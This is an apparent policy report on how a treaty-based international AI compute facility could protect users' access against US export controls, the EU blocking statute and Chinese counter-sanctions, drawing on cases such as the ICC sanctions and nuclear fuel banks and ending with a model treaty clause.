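The EU passed its blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids people and companies in the EU from complying, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex. EU courts must not recognise foreign judgments that enforce those laws, and anyone who suffers losses because of the laws can sue whoever caused the damage. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would cause it serious harm.

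The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* says the statute's annex now consists of US measures on Cuba and Iran. The annex doesn't list the Export Administration Regulations, so a company in Germany that refuses to serve the Chinese university because of US chip rules doesn't break the statute.

The Commission could change this fairly quickly. It can add a foreign law to the annex on its own unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, and it took two months to add the renewed US sanctions on Iran in 2018. To help the facility, it would have to add at least section 744.24, the new rule on data centres with customers from embargoed countries. That would be a big step, because the EU has its own reasons for keeping advanced chips away from the Russian and Chinese armed forces.

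The statute might not bind the facility. It covers companies incorporated in the EU and most people who live or do business there, but an international organisation created by treaty is not incorporated under any member state's law. Whether the statute binds the facility's suppliers matters more. Nvidia's European subsidiaries would have to obey it, but the parent company in California, which decides where the chips go, would not.

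#### Telekom and the Iranian bank

The best evidence of how much protection a blocking statute gives in practice is a dispute between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland. The bank belongs to the Iranian state, and Telekom supplied the telephone and internet lines for its Hamburg branch. The United States reimposed sanctions on the bank in November 2018, and Telekom ended the contracts within days. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, arguing that Telekom had complied with US sanctions listed in the EU's blocking statute.

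In *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's ban on complying with certain US sanctions applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to comply. A European company that stops serving a customer out of caution can therefore break the law.

Telekom had given no reason for ending the contracts, and the court said Telekom generally didn't have to. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that a company ended a contract to comply with US sanctions, the company must prove it had another motive. If it can't, a court may treat the termination as void and make the company continue the service.

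The Court of Justice of the European Union then added a limit, because EU law also protects the freedom to run a business. A national court cannot keep the contract in force if this would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. It must weigh the likely loss against the purpose of the statute, and may count it against the company if it never asked the Commission for permission to comply with the US controls.

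That limit would be a problem for the facility because the suppliers it needs most tend to have the most to lose in the United States, which gives them the best chance of escaping the statute. A maintenance contractor with half its sales in America might be able to leave without penalty, while a small Finnish cooling company with no American customers would probably have to keep working.

The EU blocking statute has more effect on suppliers that already have what the customer needs. In 2019 a Dutch court ordered Exact, a software company that a US investor had just bought, to keep serving a customer in Curaçao that did business with Cuba. Exact already had the software and could keep supplying it. But even if the Commission added every US chip rule to the statute's annex, it could not make a US factory or warehouse release a spare part.

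Germany generally bans its residents from declaring, in foreign trade, that they will take part in a boycott of another state. A German supplier that signs a promise like LUMI's to respect all US sanctions could break this rule if the promise covers a country, such as Cuba, that is not under comparable UN, EU or German sanctions. German companies usually add a sentence excluding anything German law forbids from the promise, and the facility could insist on the same wording in its contracts.

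### China can give the opposite order

China has had rules against foreign extraterritorial laws since January 2021, but its commerce ministry issued no orders under them for more than five years. It issued the first on 2 May 2026, telling people not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries, according to Vinge's *Sanctions update 3/2026* (2026).

A second set of rules took effect on 13 April 2026. China's justice ministry issued the first order under them on 15 May, against a European Commission investigation into foreign subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026). The ministry called the investigation unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction and barred every organisation and individual from carrying it out or assisting it. So China might use such an order against EU as well as US rules at the facility, for example if the EU put the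 Chinese university on a sanctions list.

Suppose BIS refused a licence for the facility's next chips because of its Chinese users, and China's commerce ministry then banned compliance with section 744.24. A Chinese bank or cable supplier that helped the facility exclude those users could face penalties at home. Under China's 2021 rules, an excluded Chinese university could also sue a company that had obeyed the US rule for damages in a Chinese court. Nvidia, which sells in both countries, might be unable to obey both countries' laws.

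Chinese law lets companies in this position ask the commerce ministry for an exemption from an order, and the ministry may grant it if it would rather keep a supplier than punish it. But the facility's access rules would then depend on permission from the Chinese government as well as the US government. A facility with a Chinese member should expect that member to object to any user ban that rests only on US law, even if no ministry has issued an order.

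### What the United States could do to a facility that refused

The mildest US response would be to require Nvidia to get a licence for the next chip delivery and then refuse it. An Entity List entry would go further because it would also restrict other suppliers, even a German dealer with B200s in its warehouse.

Suppliers sometimes leave before they have to. When BIS published its chip controls on China in October 2022, US equipment makers pulled their engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory chip company, within days. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until December.

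Fines explain much of this caution. In 2023 Seagate, a US maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. Seagate had argued that the foreign direct product rule didn't cover its drives, but BIS disagreed. A supplier's lawyers are unlikely to accept that risk to protect a Chinese chemist's right to schedule time at the facility.

The United States can also press the host state, which may be easier than pressing the facility. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese chipmaker. After US officials lobbied against the sale, the government let the licence expire. The Netherlands had no legal duty to agree, but it had many other interests in common with the United States. A host that had promised to defend the facility might also give in, especially if only a few users were affected.

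### How long would the chips last?

The United States can't switch off the B200s in the building, so a facility that refused to exclude a user could keep operating while its chips aged. The best public failure figures come from Meta, which recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. That is about 1.3 percent of the chips, or 9 percent a year.

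That figure overestimates the number of dead chips, since some faults need only a restart. The table shows how many of the facility's 20,000 B200s would still work without spares if they failed at the same rate as Meta's H100s.

| Time after the cut-off | If every fault killed a chip | If one fault in four did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18,200 | 19,500 |
| 3 years | 15,000 | 18,700 |
| 5 years | 12,400 | 17,800 |

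The one-in-four figure is only an illustration. Even in the worse case, the facility would have more than 60 percent of its chips after five years. To stay at full capacity for those five years, it would need about 2,300 spare chips in the better case and 9,100 in the worse one. At $35,000 each, the midpoint of the price range Nvidia's chief executive gave for this generation of chips, the spares would cost between $80 million and $320 million.

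These figures leave out failures of switches, power supplies and pumps. They also don't account for lost use of working chips, since one dead chip can idle the other seven in its server until an engineer moves them. Because the figures are averages, they don't show the risk of a shared defect. Titan, a US supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia chips, needed thousands of replacements after a few years because a small electrical component was corroding. If that happened at a facility that couldn't get new chips, the facility might lose half its capacity in a year or two.

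Software would probably last longer than the hardware. In 2025, Nvidia dropped its 2017 generation of data-centre chips from its main programming tools. A cut-off facility could keep using its old software after support ended, but it might stop getting security fixes much sooner, which is a serious weakness for a computer that hundreds of outside organisations log in to.

Large operators tend to plan to use their servers for five or six years. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of theirs over six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. Summit, the supercomputer that succeeded Titan, ran for six years. Operators replace hardware at that age more to save money than because it wears out, since newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

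Old chips would be less of a handicap under a compute cap. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 20,000 B200s could reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about six hours, and 5,000 would need about a day. A facility with aging chips could therefore still run any single project the treaty allowed, but its users would wait longer for their turn as its capacity declined. States might also be less willing to give up their own chips for access to a facility whose chips nobody could replace.

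### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, offers the best recent evidence of how the United States puts pressure on a treaty body. The United States is not one of the court's 125 member states. *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (Marc Weller, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the United States rejects the court's power over Americans because it never consented to it. That objection is somewhat inconsistent with US export rules, which bind foreign companies whose governments never consented to them.

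In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the International Criminal Court investigate Americans or US allies. The US first sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts, and some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court, according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). The court had also warned its American staff that they risked arrest if they returned to the US.

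#### Who cut off the prosecutor's email?

The Associated Press reported that Microsoft, which hosted Khan's email account, had blocked it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court throughout the disconnection of Khan's account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays another version, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton, a Swiss provider.

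These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court as a whole while it, or the court, removed the one person under sanctions. It is still unclear who made the decision. At a compute facility, the equivalent outcome would be that one user loses access while the service continues for everyone else.

#### The court changes its software

The court then reduced its dependence on US suppliers. By September 2026 it had replaced Microsoft's software with the German package openDesk and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also paid its staff months in advance, in case sanctions disrupted the payroll.

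But buying from European companies didn't remove the risk. That month, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court because of the danger of US sanctions. At the time, the United States had sanctioned people connected with the court but not the court itself.

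That changed on 9 October 2026, when the US Treasury put the whole court on its sanctions list. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, announced several exemptions the same day, including one for telecommunications and enterprise software (*International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). This exemption lets US companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software and has no end date, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cites a Dutch newspaper (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026). A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve US economic and security interests.

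*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that the main sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the International Criminal Court. In a survey of 100 non-profit organisations, at least 20 had already ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court, according to *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026).

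#### The blocking statute stays in the drawer

The court's supporters want the EU to add the US order to the blocking statute's annex. Al-Haq argued for this in *Defending Justice* (April 2025). After the October sanctions, the Coalition for the International Criminal Court did the same in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), warning that banks, insurers and technology companies might otherwise abandon the court. In *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), Reboul urges the Commission to act before the temporary US licence runs out. If the Parliament and the Council took the full two months to consider the change, the Commission would have to propose it by early February.

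The EU has not yet used its blocking statute to protect the court. Its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort in November, and the Commission gave no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The hesitation is reasonable, since the statute would expose European banks to conflicting EU and US rules and might not keep the court's services running. But the EU is hesitating over a court that all 27 of its members helped found or later joined, and that it says it is committed to defending. A computing facility that wanted the same protection for a Chinese university's 150 chips would have a much weaker claim to European support.

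The comparison with the court overstates the risk of sanctions. The court angered the United States by investigating Americans and Israelis, and a facility that trains crop models is unlikely to provoke sanctions on everyone who works with it. But the court's technical problem was easier to solve, because an office can move its email and documents to German software in about a year, while there is no German equivalent of the B200 for the facility to switch to.

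### The United States would pay a price too

Cutting off a facility would cost US companies sales. Replacing the facility's 20,000 B200s, at $35,000 each, would be a $700 million order. The pipeline ban similarly hurt American business. Caterpillar lost Soviet orders for pipe-laying machines to Komatsu of Japan, and European customers learned that a US licence could become worthless halfway through a contract.

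Repeated cut-offs also encourage foreign companies to design US parts out of their products. After the United States put satellites under its strict arms-export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer began to sell satellites without controlled US parts, partly so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. The United States relaxed the rules in 2014. Replacing US technology in AI chips would take much longer, because the chips depend on US designs and the plants that make them depend on US machines, but each dispute makes the investment easier to justify.

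Recent experience suggests that the costs might change a decision in Washington, but slowly. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July, after Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, the government said it would grant the licences. Nvidia would have less reason to fight for a $700 million order from a treaty facility, although support from a dozen allied governments would help somewhat.

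Those governments could also retaliate. Under a 2023 regulation, the EU can respond to economic coercion with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts, if a qualified majority of member states agrees that coercion has taken place. The most powerful European threat would be for the Netherlands to withhold ASML's lithography machines, which US chipmakers such as Intel and Micron need. But ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop production of the machines.

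## What treaty terms would protect the access guarantee?

The best protection would be a treaty that the United States joins, backed by an act of Congress that stops the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from withholding chips because of who uses the facility. Without the act, a later president could end the protection unilaterally. The host state would also have to exempt the facility from its own sanctions. Even these terms could fail, so the treaty should specify what users get if a government blocks their access.

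### Writing an exception into the EAR

The EAR's licence exceptions let exporters ship certain items without the usual licence. One covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Under eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suppliers may send equipment to the IAEA's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo without a licence, and the IAEA may take it to any country for inspections. Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, has the same right.

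Under the exception, the IAEA may use the equipment only for inspections and related checks, and it must keep control of what it takes abroad and bring it back when it no longer needs it. The exception does not cover the most sensitive items or some encryption products. People from countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism need BIS's permission to "physically or computationally access" certain powerful computers. So BIS restricted remote users even in an exception for nuclear inspectors.

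An exception for the facility would be a much bigger request than one for the IAEA, because the IAEA uses its cameras and computers itself, while the facility would exist to let other people use its chips.

An exception for the facility would also have to be in the right part of the EAR. According to BIS's *License Exceptions*, a licence exception lifts only four of the EAR's ten general prohibitions, which depend mostly on what the item is, how it was made and where it is going. Section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on remote access, is an end-use control and comes under a different prohibition, so an ordinary licence exception would not lift it. BIS would have to write the facility into section 744.24, next to the exception for recommender systems. It has done this kind of thing before in the IAEA paragraph, which separately exempts the agency's monitoring work from one of the nuclear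 end-use controls.

Another obstacle is that few license exceptions cover advanced chips. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* bars the use of the IAEA exception for B200 chips bound for a country in Group D:5, which includes China, so even the IAEA could not have used it to take one there.

Other parts of the government exception fit the facility in different ways:

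- **Cooperating governments.** The European Space Agency can qualify because all its members are on a list of friendly governments. The UN and the World Bank can't, and neither could a facility with China or Kenya as a member.
- **The International Space Station.** Exporters may send certain spacecraft items at short notice to launch sites, including those in Russia and Kazakhstan. But nobody under an end-use or end-user control may receive them.
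- **US cooperative programmes.** This exception covers joint programmes with international organisations and remains open for advanced chips. The exporter needs a contract with a US agency, and the head of the agency in charge must approve the items and the end users in writing.

The last of these is the most promising. The US Department of Energy could buy B200s from Nvidia and give them to the facility as the American contribution. But an official would still decide who the end users were, and the exception wouldn't lift section 744.24.

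### Why a president's promise is weaker than a law

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and it can order back a shipment already in transit. When BIS extended the suspension of its ownership rule in November 2026, it noted that the Export Control Reform Act lets it make such changes without prior notice and public comment.

A more formal promise is harder to undo:

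| Form of the promise | Who must agree | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licence exception | BIS and the agencies it works with | BIS, without notice |
| Agreement that the president signs alone | The president | Any later president |
| Ratified treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Probably a later president, or Congress through a later law |
| Act of Congress | Both houses and, usually, the president | Congress, through another act |

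The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran illustrates the second row. The United States agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft to Iran, including planes from Europe's Airbus, which needed US licences because they contain many US parts. Congress never voted to approve the deal. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from it, and the Treasury revoked the licences. Iran Air received three of the 100 planes it had ordered from Airbus.

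A treaty would protect access better, though perhaps by less than one would expect. In 1979 President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. A treaty promise may also need an act of Congress before US courts will enforce it.

Congress has made an exception to its own restrictions for an international project before. A 2000 law restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the space station because of concern about Russian help for Iran's missiles. By 2005 NASA needed seats on Russian rockets, so Congress created an exception with an expiry date and later extended it several times. The facility would benefit from a similar exception with no expiry date, or at least one that expires only after its chips are retired.

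The act would have to name the rules it overrides, including section 744.24 and any successor. Congress would probably want to let the president suspend the protection for national security reasons. But if the president could do so without evidence or a time limit, the facility would again depend on a president's promise.

### A standing licence for a trusted facility

BIS could instead approve the facility once and let suppliers ship to it repeatedly. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created this kind of approval for data centres in 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule then updated it and added three licence exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

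The November 2026 rule removed several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception for advanced chip manufacturing, which would not help a facility that only runs chips. It is unclear whether the data-centre status survived in either its 2024 or its 2025 form. A facility would need a written answer from BIS before relying on that status, and should ask whether it covers customers from D:5 countries.

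Ordinary licences certainly remain an option. BIS normally issues them for four years, and a single licence could cover several planned deliveries and name the users in advance. BIS could arrange this fairly easily because it could act without Congress. But it can attach conditions, as it did to KAUST's licence, and can revoke a licence without notice.

Trusted status is also easy to lose. A committee of US agencies must agree unanimously to grant it but can take it away by majority vote. In 2025, with 120 days' notice, BIS revoked the status that had let Samsung and SK Hynix freely supply their chip plants in China. It later gave them licences for 2026 only. Both companies are from South Korea, a close US ally, so a treaty body with Chinese members shouldn't expect better treatment.

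### Promising licences in advance

Supplier states have made this kind of promise for nuclear fuel. Countries that worry about losing their supply of enriched uranium have a reason to build enrichment plants, which can also produce material for bombs. A guaranteed supply weakens that reason, much as a guaranteed share of computing would weaken a state's reason to own chips.

Russia keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk for IAEA members that lose their normal supply for political reasons. That is enough for two full loads of a typical large reactor, according to Harvey in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*. Under Russia's agreement with the IAEA, reproduced in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), Russia must arrange for its export licences to be issued in good time once the IAEA's director general asks for uranium. The director general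 doesn't need approval from Russia or from the IAEA's board, where the states that caused the loss of supply might have seats.

Russia owns the uranium until it reaches the port of St Petersburg, so it could interfere with a delivery by not loading the train. The claim by Russia's ambassador to the IAEA that "no one can interfere with this process" is therefore too strong. The agreement provides only for consultations if the two sides disagree, and either can end it with a year's notice.

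Britain proposed a version closer to what the facility needs, and the United States, Russia and the EU's members co-sponsored it. Under the model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), the supplier state attaches the export licence to the agreement. The supplier state must issue that licence promptly once the supply contract is in force and the IAEA has confirmed that the buyer meets a few conditions, such as having no open dispute over inspections. It also promises not to revoke the licence except on the basis of its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards".

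The second exception is a large loophole because those standards include domestic legislation. If the facility copied this wording, BIS could publish a stricter rule and rely on it the next day. The treaty should instead use the standards in force when the supplier signed. It should also last longer than the British model's maximum of three years, since the facility would want parts for its B200s for at least five years.

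A later law can defeat a supply promise, as India found. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur nuclear plant near Mumbai for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred fuel exports to most countries that didn't accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused such inspections, and American deliveries ended a few years later. Tarapur kept running because France took over the supply in 1982, with American agreement, but a facility that used B200 chips would have no other supplier for them.

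### An exemption from the host's sanctions

If the facility is in the EU, all 27 member governments would have to agree to exempt it from Article 5n, the ban on computing for Russian organisations. Removing the exemption later would normally also take unanimous agreement, so the exemption would be more durable than anything BIS can offer.

The wording matters because an exemption means that the ban doesn't apply, whereas a derogation only lets a national authority give permission. A derogation wouldn't guarantee the Russian institute access, since the authority could refuse each request. The EU has often preferred derogations. For example, its ban on giving public contracts to Russian companies lets authorities permit contracts for intergovernmental space programmes and civil nuclear research. The 2026 exception for Russian money at three large laboratories also requires permission.

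ITER and CERN treated Russia very differently after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. ITER's founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia stayed, and in November 2022 it shipped a ring-shaped magnet, nine metres across, from St Petersburg to the reactor site in France. ITER's members contribute mostly equipment, which reduces the need for bank transfers.

Russia was an observer at CERN and had a cooperation agreement that ran for five years at a time. CERN's member states suspended its observer status in March 2022 and let the agreement expire in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access. CERN kept working with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow because it is an international organisation, even though Russia hosts it and is its largest funder.

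CERN's members made this decision themselves, and no sanctions law required it. A user whose access depends on a renewable agreement can therefore lose that access without anyone breaking a treaty. The facility's founding treaty should include the access guarantee if it is meant to last through a war.

The treaty also needs a term covering payments blocked by sanctions. Iran is a member of SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that produces intense X-rays. Shortly before the centre opened in 2017, Iran was late with its contribution because sanctions had stopped it from transferring money abroad, as Scientific American reported. US sanctions on Iranian banking were a large part of the problem. The treaty could let members pay in equipment or staff, and forbid the facility to cut off a user whose payment is blocked by sanctions.

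### How much of a veto should suppliers keep?

Supplier states have a serious argument for keeping a veto. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its November rule lets others use American technology for legitimate business while preventing uses that threaten US security. An unconditional access guarantee would make it impossible to prevent those uses. A university could get approval for a project on battery chemistry and then use the same chips to design explosives. The supplier might learn of this from an informant whose identity it could not reveal to a committee with Chinese members.

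Sensitive technology has leaked from international projects before. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had set up by treaty. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and later helped sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A remote user of an AI compute facility would have fewer chances to steal hardware designs, but could download a trained model.

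The excluded states also have a strong argument that the treaty gives users nothing new if the United States can refuse any user for any reason. Under a compute cap, a refused user's state would be worse off, because it would have given up its own chips in exchange for access.

Developing countries made a similar complaint about nuclear fuel. In 2009 the non-aligned states rejected "any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities" because of their supposed sensitivity, as Harvey recounts. When the IAEA's board approved the Angarsk reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions, eight members voted against it even though the resolution promised that states' nuclear rights "will in no way be affected", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. Russia had also planned to limit its enrichment centre at Angarsk to countries with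 no enrichment plants of their own. It dropped this condition after Argentina, Australia, Canada, South Africa and others refused to give up the right to build them, according to Yudin. A compute cap would require a similar sacrifice from states, so its guarantee would have to be considerably better than the one for uranium.

#### One list and a deadline

A reasonable compromise is to limit the grounds for a veto and how long it can last. The members would agree on one exclusion list, and being on a national list such as the US Entity List would no longer justify a veto by itself.

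The UN did something like this in Iraq. Under its oil-for-food programme, Iraq could sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods, but any member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold. By early 2002, holds covered about $5 billion of goods, and the United States had placed most of them. In May the Council adopted a list of items with possible military uses. Experts checked each contract against the list, and contracts that included no listed items no longer needed the committee's approval. The United States supported the change, perhaps because it kept control over the goods that worried it most.

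The UN's al-Qaeda sanctions provide a model for deadlines. Since 2011, if an independent ombudsperson recommends taking someone off the list, the sanctions on that person end after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep them or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Normally one state can prolong a sanction by blocking a decision, but under this rule the sanction ends if states do nothing.

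The facility could copy both ideas, but the members would still have to agree on the first list. The United States might propose hundreds of Chinese organisations, and China might reject them all. The list would probably have to start with users involved in weapons or military intelligence, and leave out companies restricted only for helping a rival industry grow.

### What if a government blocks a user anyway?

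A stock of spare parts is the simplest safeguard. The IAEA has its own uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* describes the reserve as a supplier of last resort. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed a transit contract with Russia. The facility's spares would not depend on transit because they would already be in the building where engineers need them.

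In other ways, a reserve is worse insurance for chips than for uranium. An official of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, thought the Angarsk reserve was unlikely ever to be used because the fuel market is highly competitive, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*. The market for the best AI chips is much less competitive. Uranium also keeps for decades, while a stored B200 chip becomes outdated.

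The facility would have to buy its spares early. In the July 2026 text of the EAR, the exception for replacement parts still applied to advanced chips, but it covered one-for-one replacements and excluded parts to be stored for future use. A facility that needs licences for its chips would therefore need one for its stockpile too. Enough spares for five years could cost as much as $320 million. The uranium at Angarsk was worth about $300 million in 2011, so governments have paid for insurance on this scale before.

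Using several hosts would protect users from any one host's sanctions or politics. It would help less against the United States, because every site would need the same chips. It might help with the remote-access threshold if the sites were separate enough that BIS didn't count them as linked. If the 450 B200s used by the four D:5-linked users were split evenly between two sites, each site would have 225 of them, below the limit of 333. BIS might still regard the split as a way around the rule.

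The treaty could also promise a blocked user equal capacity elsewhere. On paper, a little over 420 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, with a TPP of roughly 12,800 each, would replace the Chinese university's 150 B200s. Because of the US warnings about Ascend chips, they would have to be in a Chinese centre that the facility doesn't own, and the treaty's inspectors would need access to that centre.

The Congolese institute would be much harder to help. Its country has no AI chip industry, and a right to own 50 B200s is useless if the United States won't license them. The institute could use chips below the control threshold, but it would need at least 1,125 of them. A share of another member's data centre would be more practical, if that member could offer it without breaking the same rule.

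### A model clause

A clause that combines these ideas might read as follows, in plain words:

1. Members will let the facility serve every approved user, and will let companies supply and repair it, whatever their own rules say about the user's country, headquarters or owners.
2. The facility will refuse any user that UN sanctions forbid it to serve, and any user on a common exclusion list. Members add names to the list by a two-thirds vote, for two years at a time, on evidence of weapons, military or intelligence work.
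3. A member may object to a user within 30 days of its approval, or later if it has new evidence. The facility suspends the user while three independent experts hear the evidence in private. Access resumes after 60 days unless the experts find that such work is likely, and the user gets its lost time back.
4. When it joins, a member may name existing laws that it can't set aside. It may not add to them later.
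5. If a member's law blocks a user that the treaty would admit, that member must provide equal computing elsewhere within 30 days.
6. A dispute about one user may not delay chips or parts for anyone else. A member that leaves must give three years' notice and license everything the facility ordered before it left.

The table shows how the clause applies to the six users if their work is civilian, the United States and the EU have both joined, Congress has passed the necessary act, and the EU has named its Russia sanctions under point 4.

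| Approved user | Result under the clause | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan university | Admitted | Very little, since point 6 protects its chips from other users' disputes |
| Congolese health institute | Admitted | An objection, though it is hard to see on what evidence |
| Malaysian start-up | Admitted | A suspension of up to 60 days while the experts look into its Chinese parent |
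| Chinese university | Admitted | A US objection, and repeated ones if new evidence keeps appearing |
| Russian state institute | Blocked in the EU | Nobody may be willing to provide the replacement |
| Company on the Entity List | Depends on why the United States listed it | A place on the common list if it supplies an army |

The clause works best for the Congolese institute, which loses access under broad country rules although nobody suspects it of anything. It works reasonably well for the Chinese university, which would lose 216,000 chip-hours in a 60-day suspension. The facility could make up the loss by doubling the university's share for the next 60 days, but that would be too late for a project with a deadline during the suspension.

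The clause doesn't work for the Russian institute. The EU would have to arrange computing equivalent to 50 B200s for it elsewhere, which would probably break the ban on indirect services. Russia might have to provide the computing itself, using chips it already has, in a centre open to the treaty's inspectors. The Russian government may then reasonably question whether to join.

Washington would probably object most to point 3, because it lets three outsiders overrule the US government on national security. Congress might accept a version that lets a supplier block a user for longer, without revealing its evidence, as long as the supplier provides the replacement computing itself. That would protect the supplier's secrets and still make a veto too expensive to use casually. The excluded states would get a worse deal than under point 3, but the replacement would at least give them something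 for the chips they gave up. ITER's members accepted much less when they left every member's export controls in place.
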